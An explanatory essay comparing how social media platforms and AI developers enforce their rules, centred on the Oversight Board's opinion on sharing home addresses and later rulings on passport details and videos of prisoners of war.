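# What social media appeals and oversight boards show about enforcing AI usage policies

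## How platforms and AI developers enforce their rules

Content moderation means deciding what people may post on an online service and acting against posts and accounts that break its rules. Social media companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have moderated content for about two decades, using software to screen posts and human reviewers to judge some of them. AI chatbot developers now do something similar. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each publish a usage policy that sets out what people may and may not use their products for. They enforce these policies by blocking answers, warning users and closing accounts.

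Outsiders know far more about how enforcement goes wrong on social media than on chatbots. Platforms publish figures on appeals, and EU law requires them to explain their decisions to the users affected. Since 2020 the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta funds, has reviewed some of Meta's decisions and published its reasons. AI developers can learn more from this record the more closely their enforcement resembles that of the platforms.

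### One post and one chatbot request

Suppose a tenant in a dispute with a landlord posts the landlord's home address on Facebook and urges readers to turn up there. This is doxing, which means revealing identifying information about someone online, often to expose them to harassment. Another tenant asks a chatbot to find the landlord's address and work out the family's daily movements, perhaps planning to dox the landlord too.

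Each company starts from a written rule. Meta's public rules, the Community Standards, restrict posting private home addresses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits compiling personal information on people to harass or harm them. The policy applies to people who chat with Claude directly, businesses that build products on Claude, and those businesses' customers.

A person or an automated system then has to notice the possible violation. Other Facebook users can report the post, and Meta also runs classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a piece of content is to break a rule. Depending on the estimate, Meta's systems leave the post alone, send it to a human reviewer or remove it automatically. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), blocklists and hash-matching, which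 compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. OpenAI also takes reports from users.

A Facebook reviewer who receives the post can remove it, leave it up or, if the case is hard, escalate it to a specialist team. Meta also makes exceptions to its rules, such as the newsworthiness allowance, under which it leaves rule-breaking content up when the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. With the chatbot, software usually makes the first decision, before the tenant sees any of the answer. The model may decline to answer, or a separate filter may stop the output. People may or may not review the conversation later.

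Platforms and AI developers use similar graduated penalties. Meta can record a violation as a strike on the tenant's account, which counts towards heavier penalties, and it can impose a permanent ban immediately for the worst violations. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the response, and it bans accounts for egregious behaviour in very limited circumstances. Anthropic reserves the right to warn a user, or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access, even if it only suspects a violation.

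The tenant on Facebook should then receive a notice. Since 2024, Meta has told users which specific policy it thinks they broke, a change the Board had pressed for in several cases. Without that information, a user can hardly write a persuasive appeal. OpenAI sends account warnings by email and tells users who think a warning is mistaken to follow the appeal link in the email or fill in a form.

After the company's own appeal, a Facebook user can apply to the Oversight Board or, in the EU, to an independent dispute body. These routes exist because Meta volunteered for the first and EU law created the second, and a chatbot user cannot count on either. The last step is an audit of the whole enforcement system, in which an outside organisation examines whether the company does what it has promised or what the law requires, regardless of who won the individual cases.

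### Blocking an answer and punishing a user

AI developers enforce their rules in two layers. The output layer governs the model's answers, through refusals that developers train into the model and filters that they place around it. The account layer applies to the person or business using the model, through warnings, limits, suspensions and bans.

Anthropic's real-time safeguards may block or limit an output, but Anthropic says that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy". The filters for dangerous fields are deliberately broad. A security engineer testing their own company's network, which the policy permits, may ask for much the same code as an attacker would and get the same block. For this reason, Anthropic lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI can also take an intermediate measure, which is to stop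 a user from sharing a chat that contains a problematic prompt or answer.

An AI developer can block a risky answer without recording a violation against the user. Social media has no close equivalent. When Meta removes a post under the Community Standards, it has found a violation, which can count against the account. Being able to block an answer without such a finding makes it easier for an AI developer to be cautious, but it also means that many wrong blocks are never disputed, because the user rephrases the question or gives up.

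### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is an enforcement action against someone who broke no rule, and a false negative is a violation that enforcement missed. The Oversight Board calls these overenforcement and underenforcement, and its review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, contains examples of both. Meta removed a news report about a Taliban spokesperson's statement that girls' schools would reopen, because it read the post as praise for a dangerous organisation. Meta also left up a video of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay, even though three moderators looked at it. The video broke four Community Standards and exposed the men's identities.

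A company can trade missed violations for false flags, or the reverse, by changing how certain a classifier must be before anything happens, but it cannot eliminate both that way. When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless requests than violations. In a hypothetical case, ten million people each send a chatbot one request, and 1,000 of the requests break a rule. A classifier that flags 90% of the violations and 0.1% of the harmless requests would flag 900 violators and about 10,000 people who did nothing wrong. If the company banned everyone flagged, about eleven in twelve bans would be wrong. The same classifier might still be adequate for choosing which conversations a human should read, or for withholding a single answer.

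An error figure therefore means little unless readers know which enforcement action it refers to. A person whose request is blocked by mistake doesn't get an answer, but one who is banned by mistake can lose their saved work and a tool they use for their job. If the account belongs to a business, its customers may lose the service too.

### How the Oversight Board works

Facebook (now Meta) announced the Oversight Board in 2018, amid complaints that the company left dangerous content up while removing legitimate speech under vague rules. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its charter provides for 11 to 40 members, who serve three-year terms (Oversight Board, 2023).

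Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already committed. Meta also appoints the trustees, who can remove a Board member for breaching the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. In May 2026, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would keep the Board running through 2028. Quartz (2026) reported that the amount was undisclosed and that an earlier commitment was at least $30 million a year for three years. The trust protects the Board well against retaliation for a particular ruling, but less well against Meta losing interest, since the company decides whether to add money.

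Users can apply to the Oversight Board if Meta removed their post or left up a post they reported. They must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and then have 15 days to apply. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult. The Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) describes how the Board selects cases. Staff draw up a longlist, and a committee of Board members cuts it to a shortlist. Meta's lawyers can then strike out ineligible cases, such as those in which a ruling could lead to criminal liability. The committee picks the cases to hear from those that remain. A panel of five members decides each case, with at least one member from the region that the content mainly affects.

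The committee looks for cases with the greatest potential to guide later decisions and policies. The rulings are therefore useful for their reasoning about hard problems, but Meta's error rate can't be worked out from the share of cases it loses before the Board, because the cases aren't a representative sample.

The Board issues three kinds of case decision. A standard decision is an in-depth review with recommendations. The Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) allow up to 90 days to select a case and set a target of deciding it within 90 days of announcing the selection, so a user may wait half a year. An expedited decision takes at most 30 days and is for exceptional cases with urgent offline consequences. In 2023 the Board used this procedure to reinstate, behind a warning screen, a video of a kidnapping during the Hamas-led attack on Israel. The Board issues a summary decision when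 Meta reverses its own decision after the Board has picked the case. In a 2026 example from the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, five users had appealed against the removal of posts that used slurs in a self-referential or positive way.

Meta must carry out any of these decisions within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must also check whether identical posts in a similar context remain on its services and, if it has the capacity, apply the decision to them too. The Board can also recommend that Meta rewrite a rule or change a review process. Meta must reply publicly to a recommendation within 60 days but may decline it. The same applies to policy advisory opinions, in which the Board advises on a whole policy at Meta's request.

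The difference comes from what Meta agreed to give up. Under the charter, the Board can instruct Meta to allow or remove a given piece of content, but it has no powers beyond those listed. Meta kept the power to write its rules and design its systems. A ruling on the landlord's address would take almost no work to carry out, while a recommendation on how to detect addresses could mean rebuilding software that handles billions of posts. Yet the recommendations affect far more people than the rulings do, and by the Board's count Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300.

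The Board also cannot review private messages or content on WhatsApp or Messenger. Under the bylaws, users can appeal decisions on individual posts, photos, videos and comments, but not yet decisions on whole pages or profiles. Meta may refer other types of content to the Board. It may also refuse the Board's requests for information for legal, privacy, safety or technical reasons.

### The human rights test

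The Board checks Meta's decisions against the company's own policies and values and against international human rights law. Its test for restrictions on speech comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that protects freedom of expression. A restriction has to pass all three parts of the test.

A rule must be clear, precise and public, so that people can tell in advance what they may not post. Meta failed to meet this standard in a 2025 case about symbols used by hate groups, because its internal criteria for identifying them were much broader than its public explanation. An AI usage policy can have the same defect if a developer's filters or reviewers apply a broader rule than the one users can read.

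The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights, national security or public order. A company's wish to avoid bad publicity would not qualify. Most rules against doxing protect other people's rights, since people like the landlord have a right to privacy and to safety at home.

Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. This means that it helps achieve its aim, that no milder measure would work, and that the harm to speech does not outweigh the benefit. Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", had a respectable aim but failed this test. Meta removed posts that used the word near the name of a person or group it had designated as dangerous, because it presumed that such posts glorified terrorism. The Board found that the word has many meanings and is not always praise, and called for an end to automatic removal.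 The same test applies to penalties. A permanent ban is hard to justify if deleting one address and explaining the rule would have protected the landlord just as well.

Human rights treaties bind governments, not companies, and the Oversight Board concedes that applying them to Meta takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination". An AI developer that adopted the same test would also be choosing to apply standards written for governments. It could use the test's questions without accepting a court-like body to answer them.

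### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) turns several of the steps above into legal duties, but for different sets of services. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, four of them matter most here:

- Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, must give the user a clear statement of reasons when they restrict content or suspend an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks their terms.
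- Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and may not leave the answer to automation alone. Micro and small firms are generally exempt.
- Online platforms, with the same exemption, must also engage in good faith with out-of-court dispute bodies, independent organisations that a national regulator has certified to review such decisions but that cannot bind either side.
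- Very large online platforms and very large online search engines must pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large" search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The additional duties, which include audits, are to apply by January 2027. The duties on complaints and out-of-court disputes apply to online platforms rather than search engines, so the designation does not by itself give a banned ChatGPT user access to a dispute body. It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that it is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while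 much ordinary chat involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function in OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system", but the Commission has not yet settled the point.

### Where the comparison with social media is weak

The comparison between social media platforms and AI developers works best for account suspensions. Suspending someone from ChatGPT is much like suspending them from Instagram, and in both cases the suspended person needs a reason, a way to respond to it and someone to review the decision. The comparison is weaker for what happens inside a conversation.

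Chats, unlike posts, usually have no audience that could report a violation. If someone posts the landlord's address on Facebook, users can report it, journalists can write about it, and the landlord may well hear of it. When someone extracts the same address from a chatbot, the landlord has no way of knowing. OpenAI accepts reports about chats that a user has shared, but the great majority are never shared. Developers therefore depend on their own detection more than platforms do, and the violations they miss can stay hidden indefinitely. Closer monitoring reduces privacy, because it means having software or staff read private conversations. The Board's rulings offer little guidance on that trade-off, since private messages are outside its remit.

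The company's own model also writes the answer. A platform judges someone else's words, and its options are mostly to remove them, label them or show them to fewer people. An AI developer can also change what its model writes. The model could decline to give the landlord's address and explain how a tenant serves legal papers through a court, which is better than either blocking the request or fully complying. But it is harder to assign blame when the model writes some of the words. If its reply includes private details that the user never asked for, the developer is at fault, and a strike against the user would be unjust. The DSA reflects the older situation, in which users supply the content. It defines content moderation as action against information "provided by recipients of the service", which fits a prompt much better than a model's reply.

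The harm from a chatbot's answer often depends on what the user does afterwards. A doxing post is harmful because it is public, so a reviewer can see most of what there is to judge. An address given in a private chat might be used to send a wedding invitation or to stalk someone. Platform reviewers also struggle to judge intent, as the Board's cases on figurative threats and coded language show, but they can read the replies to see how the audience understood the post. Anthropic's rule against doxing depends on the user's purpose, which a developer has to infer from the conversation and perhaps the account's history. The developer has to do this before any harmful act has taken place, and often never finds out whether one did.

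## Writing a doxing rule: the Oversight Board's opinion on home addresses

In June 2021 Meta asked the Oversight Board when people should be allowed to post someone's home address on Facebook or Instagram. Meta already banned most such posts, but it made an exception for addresses that were "publicly available" and worried that this exception protected posts that put people in danger. The request was not tied to a particular case.

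The Oversight Board's *Policy Advisory Opinion 2021-01 on the Sharing of Private Residential Information* followed in February 2022. It was the Board's first policy advisory opinion (PAO) and contained 17 recommendations. Before publishing it, the Board received 43 public comments, 29 of them from the United States and Canada, held two workshops, and commissioned research on doxing and data protection law. It also asked Meta 26 questions, because the guidance for deciding whether an address stayed up was largely internal. Meta replied to the recommendations in April 2022 in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on Sharing Residential Information*.

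### The rule Meta started with

Facebook's Privacy Violations policy, one of the Community Standards, prohibited posting home addresses except to promote a charitable cause, to find missing people, animals or objects, or to contact a business. The rule on photographs of the outside of a home was narrower. Meta removed a photograph only if all four of these conditions held:

- The home was a single-family house, or the post gave the unit number.
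- The post identified the city or neighbourhood, or included a map pin.
- The post identified a resident.
- That resident objected, or the post was part of organising a protest against them.

Both rules had an exception for "publicly available" information. The policy's introduction said that private information may become public through news coverage, court filings, press releases or other sources, and that Meta may then allow it. Internal guidance gave reviewers specific criteria for applying this. Information counted as public once at least five news outlets had published it, or if it came from an organisation's own financial statements, unsealed court records, professional and business licences, sex offender registries, or press releases from governments and police.

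The guidance excluded property deeds, estate agents' advertisements and police reports, even though anyone may be able to see them. So the test did not depend on how easily a stranger could find the address, or on why someone was posting it. If the landlord in the earlier example had put a home address on a business licence, the privacy policy could have allowed the tenant's post to stay up, even though the post urged readers to go there. Another rule, such as the one on threats, might still have applied.

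### Why the Board rejected the exception

An address in a court file is public in a limited sense, because a person has to know the file exists and take the trouble to get it. A Facebook post can show the same address to thousands of people who never went looking for it. The Oversight Board thought this wider reach significantly increased the risk of harm, so an address already being on record did not show that posting it was safe.

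The five-outlet test was also easy to cheat. "Media outlets" is a broad term that includes organisations with no ethical standards for journalism, and the Board pointed out that a malicious person could fake news articles containing an address to keep a post online.

The more basic defect was that reviewers applying the exception checked only the source of the address and never assessed the risk of harm. The harm from doxing depends heavily on who lives at the address. The Board noted that it falls disproportionately on women, children, LGBTQIA+ people, minorities, journalists and human rights defenders, and that it varies with how well local law and police protect people. It ranges from distress and loss of work to injury and death, and can extend to relatives and neighbours.

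If harm depends on context, a reviewer who sees only the post will often misjudge it, and the Board accepted that objective, universal signs of danger are hard to write down. It concluded that the rule should protect privacy by default, rather than rely on frontline reviewers to estimate the danger in each case, because the harm is very difficult to undo once an address has been shared.

The necessity part of the Board's human rights test also required it to consider milder measures. Meta could have dropped the five-outlet test but kept the allowance for official records, put a warning screen over addresses, or shown the posts to fewer people. The Board found that none of these would prevent the harm, though it gave little evidence. This is convincing for warning screens, because a single person who clicks through can turn up at the home. It is less clearly true for court records, which are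 much harder to fake than news sites. Keeping the allowance for them would have met the objection about cheating, but reviewers would still have left addresses up without considering the risk.

### Homes in the news

The Oversight Board recognised that its proposal would lead Meta to take down more news articles, and that news organisations might change what they cover or leave out details to avoid removals and suspensions. It therefore treated photographs of homes more leniently than addresses. A photograph of a house is less likely than its address to lead someone there, and journalists are more likely to need the photograph for a story.

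The Board wanted Meta to allow a photograph of a house when the house was the focus of the story. It gave the examples of a politician accused of embezzlement after acquiring a lavish house, a candidate who lives outside the district, and a campaigner for lower carbon emissions who owns homes with a large carbon footprint. The allowance would cover reporting on a past protest but not a post organising a future protest against the resident.

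### Protests outside officials' homes

Removing the exception would also have made it a violation to post the address of the White House or 10 Downing Street. The Board recommended allowing people to post addresses and images of residences that governments provide to senior officials, for protests or any other purpose. Officials work in these buildings, can expect less privacy there, and usually have state security.

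Officials' private homes were the harder case, because the right of peaceful assembly strongly protects political protest. The Board considered allowing protests at private homes generally, or only at the homes of adult public figures, and rejected both. A private home may have no security, and other people live in it or next to it. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, doxing led to mass harassment of officials and their families. Meta's definition of a public figure was also so broad that it could include journalists, election officials, abortion providers and dissidents. The Board thought Meta was "in no position" to decide who was a worthy target of a protest at home.

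Courts have also treated the home as special. The Board cited *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a local ban on picketing homes. It also cited *Alkaya v. Turkey* (2012), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated a famous person's privacy by failing to protect them after a newspaper published their address.

Before restricting a protest, a government is supposed to ask whether the protesters have another suitable place within sight and sound of their target. A content reviewer cannot tell that from a post. The Board also argued that a company's ban is less severe than a state's because people can still organise with other tools or protest at the official's workplace. That argument is weaker than it looks, because in the same opinion the Board calls social media "instrumental" in organising protests, and a small group may have no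 other way to reach people. The danger to residents and the likelihood that reviewers would often make mistakes are stronger reasons not to allow posts that share private home addresses for protests.

Meta accepted the recommendation on official residences where it could identify them accurately. Even this simple category needed more definition, because New York may provide its mayor with a house, but most mayors live in their own. Meta decided to rely on its existing guidance about which positions, such as ambassador or head of state, usually come with a residence.

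### Newsworthiness allowances as a protection for journalism

The Board relied on the newsworthiness allowance for other journalism. Reporters investigating corruption, tax evasion or money laundering may need to show which property the money bought. Meta's policy team grants these allowances after weighing the risk of harm, which reviewers never did under the "publicly available" exception. The team considers the content rather than whether the author is a journalist.

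In November 2021, Meta told the Oversight Board that it had applied its newsworthiness allowance to privacy violations "approximately five" times in the previous 12 months. Its policy team handled thousands of escalations a year, and Meta said it considered all of them for newsworthiness.

The figure is less damning than it first appears. While the "publicly available" exception was in force, a report that repeated a widely published address did not need an allowance, so the number should have risen once Meta removed the exception. An allowance can be narrow, covering one post, or scaled, meaning that Meta instructs reviewers everywhere to leave up a whole class of posts, so five allowances might have covered many more than five posts. Meta (2023) first published separate totals for narrow and scaled allowances in the third quarter of 2023. Outsiders also don't know how many newsworthy posts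 Meta removed under the privacy policy, so they can't tell what share of the deserving cases received an allowance.

A more serious problem is how posts reach the policy team. The Board understood that frontline reviewers had no criteria for recognising newsworthy posts and no clear way to escalate them. Posts reached the team for other reasons, such as a crisis or a difficult decision, and the team then sometimes found them newsworthy. The Board asked Meta to write and publish criteria for escalation. Meta refused. It said its training already told reviewers they could escalate such posts, and that reviewers used their regional and cultural knowledge to spot them. Even on Meta's account, a local reporter's article stays up only if a reviewer working quickly recognises its importance without written criteria.

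An exception that works this way can save a prominent story, but it cannot be the main protection for everyday journalism. The Board seems to have recognized this, because it argued for a separate exception for photographs partly on the grounds that allowances are rare. For addresses, it made a more practical proposal, which was for Meta to hide the post briefly and restore it if the author removed the private details. A report on a minister's unexplained mansion, for example, would lose little if it left out the house number.

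The allowance also affects the person whose address stays up. In an earlier case, in 2021, the Board asked Meta to notify people who report a post if the post breaks the rules but stays up in the public interest. Meta's tracker, *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated in June 2026, still lists that request as "assessing feasibility". Someone who reports a post containing their own address may therefore never learn that Meta agreed it broke the rules.

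### Consent that a reviewer cannot check

People sometimes want others to share their address, for example to advertise a garage sale. The Oversight Board recommended letting users reshare an address if the resident had posted it or agreed to its publication, but said Meta should never presume consent. Meta objected that someone could reshare a person's own post to abuse them. People at the Board's roundtables said users often give an address in a Facebook group for one purpose and then lose control of it. The Board thought a quick way to withdraw consent would deal with this.

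Meta turned the proposal down because it is "often impossible to know" whether a resident has agreed. Meta had the better argument on the broader part of the proposal, because a reviewer sees only the post, not the conversation behind it, and anyone doxing an enemy can claim to have permission. Its argument was weaker when the resident had already posted the address on Facebook, since Meta could in principle find the original post. Even so, a tool for withdrawing consent helps only after the resident has discovered the new post, and by then other people may have copied the address.

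Meta does accept this kind of evidence for less sensitive details. *Privacy Violations*, Meta's current policy, allows users to share another person's contact details if that person has made them public, unless Meta establishes that the person did not consent. The policy has no such exception for private home addresses. The difference is reasonable because changing a phone number is much easier than moving house.

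### What Meta accepted and refused

In April 2022 Meta agreed to carry out five of the 17 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused five and said it would study the other six. The table shows its answers on the main points and the status it gave them in the June 2026 tracker. These statuses are Meta's own ratings, and "complete" can mean that it carried out only part of a recommendation.

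| The Board's recommendation | Meta's answer, April 2022 | Meta's status, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "publicly available" exception for homes | Accepted | Complete |
| Allow photographs of a home that is the focus of a news story | Accepted | Complete |
| Allow official residences | Accepted | Complete |
| Publish criteria for escalating newsworthy posts | Refused | Refused |
| Allow resharing with the resident's consent | Refused | Refused |
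| Give people a quick way to request removal | Under study | Complete |
| Create a channel for victims of doxing | Refused | Refused |
| Treat malicious doxing as a severe violation | Under study | Refused |
| Let authors edit out private details after a removal | Under study | Complete, in part |
| Publish enforcement data for the privacy policy | Refused | Refused |

Meta was most willing to change the wording of its rules. Most of its refusals were about how it would enforce them or what it would tell the public about enforcement.

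The Board's proposed channel for victims would have been open to people without a Facebook account, since they can be doxed there too. Victims could have explained why the post put them in danger, and Meta would have given priority to people from groups at higher risk. Meta replied that it was at an early stage of building new support channels and could not commit to one for doxing. It pointed to its existing reporting tools and its work with more than 850 safety organisations, including helplines. At the time, reporting a privacy violation meant clicking through two menus and then searching for the term. Meta was testing a more prominent option, and it has since marked as complete a recommendation to let users add context to a report. Adding context helps victims who have accounts, but it does not give people without accounts the direct channel the Board proposed.

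The Board also wanted Meta to temporarily suspend accounts that shared an address as part of malicious action that created a risk of violence or harassment. At the time, Meta applied only a standard strike for doxing. Meta (2023) studied the idea and rejected it in its update for the last quarter of 2022, saying it would be difficult to apply at scale and did not fit planned changes to the penalty system. Specialist teams could still impose harsher restrictions in egregious cases.

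Meta's refusal to publish data on its privacy enforcement makes all the other changes harder to judge. Meta told the Oversight Board that its error rates under the privacy policy were generally in line with those for other policies, but it gave no numbers. It was not using automation to find new privacy violations, and most removals followed a user's report. The Board asked Meta to add the policy to its regular enforcement report and to show how many privacy removals followed government requests. Meta declined both, citing other priorities. A stricter rule on addresses should protect more residents but also lead Meta to remove more legitimate posts. Outsiders can't measure either effect without these figures.

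Meta rates the Board's recommendation for a quick removal tool as complete, but the missing data also casts doubt on that rating. The Board had said it would consider the tool in place once Meta's transparency reports showed that the company acted on requests promptly and consistently, and Meta still refuses to include the privacy policy in its enforcement report.

### Did Meta remove the exception?

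At the time, Engadget's *Meta will close a loophole in its doxxing policy* described the end of the exception as one of the most notable changes. Meta expected to finish by the end of 2022 but missed that date. In February 2023, it reported that it had removed residential information from the "publicly available" exception in a draft of its new guidance, and said it would include the change in both the Community Standards and the guidance for reviewers. Three months later, Meta (2023) was still "planning to update" the guidance and hoped to finish by the next quarterly report. The Meta tracker now marks the recommendation as fully implemented.

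The public policy does not make this clear. The version of Meta's policy online in November 2026 keeps the old introduction, which says that news reports, court records and other sources can make private details public. It then adds, "When that happens, we may allow the information to be posted." The text does not say that home addresses are treated differently.

Meta did rewrite the detailed rules, according to the policy's change log, which gives no dates. Addresses used to be listed with other contact details, such as phone numbers and emails. They now have their own section, with exceptions for charitable causes, missing people and animals, the owners of missing objects, contacting a business, and official residences. Meta allows photographs of a home that is the focus of a news story unless they are posted to organise a protest against the resident. In response to the Board's complaint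 about vagueness, Meta also specified that naming a city or neighbourhood is enough to locate a home only if the city has fewer than 50,000 residents.

The exceptions for addresses don't include prior publication, but they didn't before the rewrite either, so its absence doesn't show that Meta ended the old exception. That exception rested on internal guidance and on the sentence in the introduction, which is still there. The most likely explanation is that Meta changed the guidance, as it reports, and kept the sentence for other kinds of private information. If so, Meta kept its promise in its instructions to reviewers but left the public text misleading. A journalist who finds an address in a court record can read that Meta may allow it, while a reviewer probably has instructions to remove it. This falls short of the clarity that the Board's human rights test requires, and Meta could fix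 it by adding a few words to the introduction.

The public text also doesn't define what it means to identify a resident. The Board had asked whether a full name was necessary, or whether a photograph or a description would do. In a small town, a person's job may be enough to identify them, and a post that gives the address of "the person who certified this election result" can endanger someone without naming them. Meta promised in 2022 to publish its criteria. The current policy says only that the content "identifies the resident(s)", and the tracker lists the work as in progress.

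### Consistency is not enough

Meta's reviewers have to make quick, consistent decisions all over the world, so Meta gives them rules that require little judgement, such as the five-outlet test, and leaves judgement to specialist teams. Two reviewers who count news outlets will usually reach the same answer. But if Meta had checked the test only by measuring how often reviewers agreed, the test could have scored very well while dangerous posts stayed online.

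The Board's replacement is about as easy to apply as the old rule, because reviewers remove almost every private address and specialists make the rare exceptions. The main change is in the kind of mistake. The old exception left up some posts that exposed residents to harm, while the new rule removes more harmless ones, such as a neighbour's notice about someone else's garage sale. This is a good tradeoff for addresses, because an author can usually post again without the address, but a resident cannot make strangers forget it. It is worse for journalists if they never get the chance to edit.

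Meta's rewrite also includes a rule that targets the harm more directly. It prohibits sharing partial addresses, such as a street name or postcode, to organise protests against the resident or surveillance of them. A reviewer can often see that purpose in the post itself. For example, a tenant who names the landlord's street and tells people to gather there breaks the rule, but neighbours can still mention the street when recommending a café.

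An AI developer would repeat Meta's original mistake if it let a chatbot supply any personal detail already on the public web. Reviewers could apply that rule consistently, but obscure records protect people partly because they take effort to find, and a chatbot that can search the web finds them for the user. Although its answer reaches one person rather than thousands, that may be enough to cause harm if the person is a stalker. Before adopting such a rule, a developer could test it on cases that experts have already sorted by likely harm and count how many dangerous requests it would allow.

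## Later privacy rulings and the hard cases they exposed

In its opinion on home addresses, the Oversight Board told Meta to protect privacy by default and leave the rare exceptions to specialists. Between 2023 and 2026, the Board ruled on several posts that tested this approach. Each identified someone in a way that Meta's rules prohibited, and most also informed the public about a serious wrong. The Board had little trouble finding violations but found it harder to decide when a post that broke the rules should stay up anyway. Two of the rulings split its members.

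### A torn passport

In August 2025, a leading German news agency posted a photograph on Facebook of a torn Russian passport with the personal details page face up. It belonged to a dual German and Russian citizen. Russia had convicted him of treason for photographing a military unit near his home, and later released him in a prisoner swap. At a press event he tried to burn the passport, but the wind blew out the fire, so he tore it up and said he was ashamed of Russia.

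A passport number is personally identifiable information (PII), which Meta defines as information that uniquely identifies an individual. Meta prohibits people from posting PII, including their own. Many of its other policies make exceptions for posts that condemn something or raise awareness of it, but the PII rule has no such exception. According to the Oversight Board's *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting* (2026), Meta argued that people may not fully appreciate the risks of publishing their own details, such as identity theft and retaliation, and that good intentions do not reduce those risks.

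Meta has no classifier dedicated to finding PII. A general classifier, trained to detect harmful posts likely to spread, flagged the photograph within hours, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Two hours later, a second classifier, designed to detect the most viral potential violations, put the post in a review queue. Several reviewers found that it broke the rule. If an ordinary user had posted it, Meta would probably have removed it then. Because the author was a news outlet, the post went through cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for high-profile users, and specialists left it up under the newsworthiness allowance.

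Meta then referred the case to the Board. In *Passport Biodata Shown in News Reporting* (2026), Meta described a tension between privacy and free expression, and asked whether people should have more freedom to share their own personally identifiable information in a protest.

The Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the photograph up. The majority agreed with Meta mainly because the man had destroyed his passport in front of the press, which made publicity central to his protest. He had already left Russia, and the Russian authorities knew what was in his passport. The majority thought Meta should respect his choice to accept the remaining risks.

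A minority thought the post should have been removed, because criminals could misuse the details and Russia has a record of pursuing its critics abroad, sometimes through private proxies. They also pointed out that the man had first tried to burn the passport, which would have destroyed the details before anyone could photograph them. They called it "far-fetched" to infer from the torn passport that he consented to publication.

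The minority's point about the fire is a good one. The man clearly wanted people to see him destroy the passport, but that doesn't show that he wanted them to read its number. The majority relied partly on his not having reported the post, though it conceded that this was not consent. It also didn't explain why the agency needed to show the details when a blurred photograph would have conveyed the same protest.

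### An exception that would not cover its own case

Meta reported only 44 newsworthiness allowances for the year to June 2025, down from 69 for the year to June 2023. The majority therefore wanted a specific exception for adults who post their own PII as political speech, for example to protest, raise awareness or condemn something. The exception would depend on the person's choice to share the information, so Meta would not have to judge how much the public needed to see the post.

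This exception would not have covered the German agency's photograph, because the agency was posting someone else's passport. The majority knew this and said the exception would complement the newsworthiness allowance. A protester could post their own torn passport, but a journalist who photographed the same protest would still need a specialist's approval.

Meta had warned the Board that malicious users would expose other people and claim to be protesting. Limiting the exception to a person's own details mostly deals with this, since someone doxing an enemy would have to pose as the victim. A reviewer could sometimes check for impersonation by comparing the name on the document with the name on the account. Judging whether the post is political would be harder, and Meta said even human reviewers might struggle to assess intent consistently.

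The Oversight Board made the exception conditional on Meta first developing the technology to recognise such posts. It separately recommended that Meta use its newer AI systems to find PII. Some protest posts currently stay up only because no classifier detects passport numbers. If Meta improves PII detection before it adds the exception, it will remove more of the speech that the majority wanted to protect.

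In August 2026, Meta said it would partly implement both recommendations and listed the work as in progress. It rejected a third recommendation, to explain publicly how it weighs factors such as political speech and conditions in the country when considering a newsworthiness allowance. In November 2026, the online privacy policy still prohibited PII "of the poster or others", so Meta had not yet written the exception into its public rules.

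### Two videos of prisoners of war

Meta also prohibits posts that reveal a prisoner of war's identity or location, whether by name, identification number or face. The Geneva Conventions protect prisoners from insults and "public curiosity", and a captive cannot meaningfully consent to being filmed. Meta's internal guidance required removal even when the user was condemning the captors, so such a post could stay up only under the newsworthiness allowance.

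The Oversight Board's *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023) concerned footage posted in October 2022 by a Facebook page that documented alleged war crimes by Azerbaijan. It appeared to show Azerbaijani soldiers pulling captured Armenians from rubble while someone shouted abuse at an injured man. Black squares covered the soldiers' faces but not the prisoners'. The caption accused Azerbaijan of torture. Meta left the video up behind a warning screen, and the Board agreed with that decision.

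The Board accepted that the footage could humiliate the prisoners and expose their families to ostracism or violence. But the footage was also evidence of possible war crimes, and it showed that some of the men had been alive when captured. The deciding factor was how people were using such videos in this war. Meta had found no evidence that the videos were contributing to further mistreatment, and it had seen international organisations use them to pressure Azerbaijan.

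The evidence of benefit is stronger than the evidence that the videos did no harm, because mistreatment in detention usually happens out of sight. The Board also said the post had contributed to the pressure on Azerbaijan in real time. That is plausible for the footage, which was circulating on Twitter, but less so for this post, which had fewer than 100 views on a page with fewer than 1,000 followers.

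The same rule led to the opposite result in the Oversight Board's *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive*. In August 2023, a Facebook user posted a video in which a member of the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, displayed a captured foreigner and promised to hunt down the group's opponents. The captive's face was visible. The caption neither condemned the capture nor reported on it as news, and it repeated the speaker's hostility towards foreigners fighting for the other side. The Board found that Meta should have removed the post because it both exposed a prisoner and passed on the message of a group Meta had designated as dangerous.

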